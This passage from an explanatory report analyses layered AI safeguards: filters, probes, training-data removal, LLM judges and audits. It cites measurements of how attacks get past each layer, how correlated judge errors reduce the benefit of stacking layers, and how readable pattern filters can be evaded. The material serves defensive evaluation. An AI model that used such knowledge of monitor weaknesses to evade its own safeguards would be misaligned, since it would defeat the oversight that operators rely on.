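A filter doesn't affect the model's skills on requests it lets through, but other external safeguards do. Zhang and colleagues found that defences that rewrite the prompt, or make the model analyse the user's intentions first, often lowered accuracy, while the simple statistical check left it nearly unchanged. Agents protected by CaMeL also complete fewer tasks. When developers filter training data, they give up the dangerous skill on purpose, and how much this weakens the model depends on how much useful skill is lost too. Moonshot kept general programming in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit that loss.

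### Speed of repair

External filters are the easiest safeguard to repair. A company that runs its own service can retrain a filter on a new jailbreak and swap it in without changing the model. It can also upgrade the filter when better small models become available. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, a newer second-stage classifier alone cut the compute needed for checking by a factor of three, with no change to the guarded model.

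Activation probes need more work when the guarded model changes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested the same safeguards around two models. Filters that read only the prompt blocked the same share of attacks on both. A probe retrained for each model blocked none of one kind of attack on the first model and 49% on the second.

Because a filter is easy to replace, it can also change without the operator noticing, particularly if another company runs it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 to judge the actions of AI agents, but got the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered.

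Repairs to the weights take longer. The extra training may be quick, but it can damage other skills, so the developer has to test the whole model again. A flaw in the pretraining data is harder to fix. Further training can sometimes suppress what the model learned from it, but removing it at the source means pretraining a new model, which takes weeks or months for a leading system.

Developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. They can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. For open-weight models, the safeguards that are hardest to repair therefore most need to be right before release. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

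### How far outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a product can attack it and count the failures, but the product may change afterwards. Eight of the nine model names that Jordan used didn't refer to a fixed version, so someone who repeats the tests later may be testing a different version.

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that access to a model's inputs and outputs alone can't guarantee safety. They therefore conclude that a government or other auditing body should have access to the model's internals, such as its weights.

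Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's weights. The weights are the most valuable thing many developers own, and a leaked copy can't be recalled. Auditors could work on the developer's own computers, which would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it.

Even with access to the weights, an auditor might not find a hidden weakness among billions of numbers. The theorems show only that an auditor without access can miss one. The weights also contain no record of what a developer removed from the training data. To check that, an auditor could inspect the data, or train a copy of the model on the missing subject and see how quickly the knowledge comes back, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own models.

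Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because any researcher can examine them without asking permission. The simplest external filters are also easy to inspect. Yang tested one made of 174 text patterns. But an attacker who reads the patterns can write something that matches none of them.

### When layers help

Layering safeguards helps only to the extent that the layers miss different attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which all the layers fail under the same conditions, so the extra ones add nothing.

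Suppose two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, they both miss

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25% of attacks. If the same attacks beat both, they still miss 5%. In between, the answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their failures. If each misses a share $p$ of attacks, the fraction that gets past both is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

At a correlation of 0.4, the two safeguards together miss just over 2%, more than eight times the independent figure.

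Yang measured correlations of about that size between AI models used as judges. The test had 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should have blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would both have missed the same 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Errors overlapped nearly as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one.

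Pairing a judge with the written patterns worked much better. Alone, the patterns missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and the judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Text patterns and language models make different kinds of mistakes. But the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a cloud computing set they weren't written for, so a layer that fails independently can still miss a lot. The experiment didn't include attacks adapted to beat both layers.

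Testing a layer alone can mislead a developer about how much it adds to the whole system. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing, the pattern filter's misses fell by a fifth, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the combined system caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught every action that the new patterns caught.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers of safeguards around Vicuna, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and tested them with attacks designed to get past them. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. One layer, a separate guard model, cut this to 3%, and all seven together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With only the other six layers, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, though the researchers had predicted 47% from attacks on each layer separately.

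Much of the overlap between layers arose because some harmful requests were easy to get answered whatever safeguard was in place. This accounted for about 71% of the association between the layers other than the guard model, and for 34% on a second model with stronger safety training. These figures depend on the model and the attack, so a developer can't apply them to another system.

The seven layers also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the model alone. That included 23 of the 100 requests that no single layer had refused. Some layers changed the prompt or how the model answered, which led to refusals that none of them caused alone.

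If any one layer can block a request, each added layer increases false refusals, even when the layers don't interfere with each other. Two independent filters that each wrongly stop 0.05% of traffic would together stop about 10,000 exchanges in 10 million. A developer can avoid this by blocking only when both filters flag an exchange, but an attacker then has to get past only one of them. If each filter independently misses 5% of attacks, the pair would miss 9.75%.
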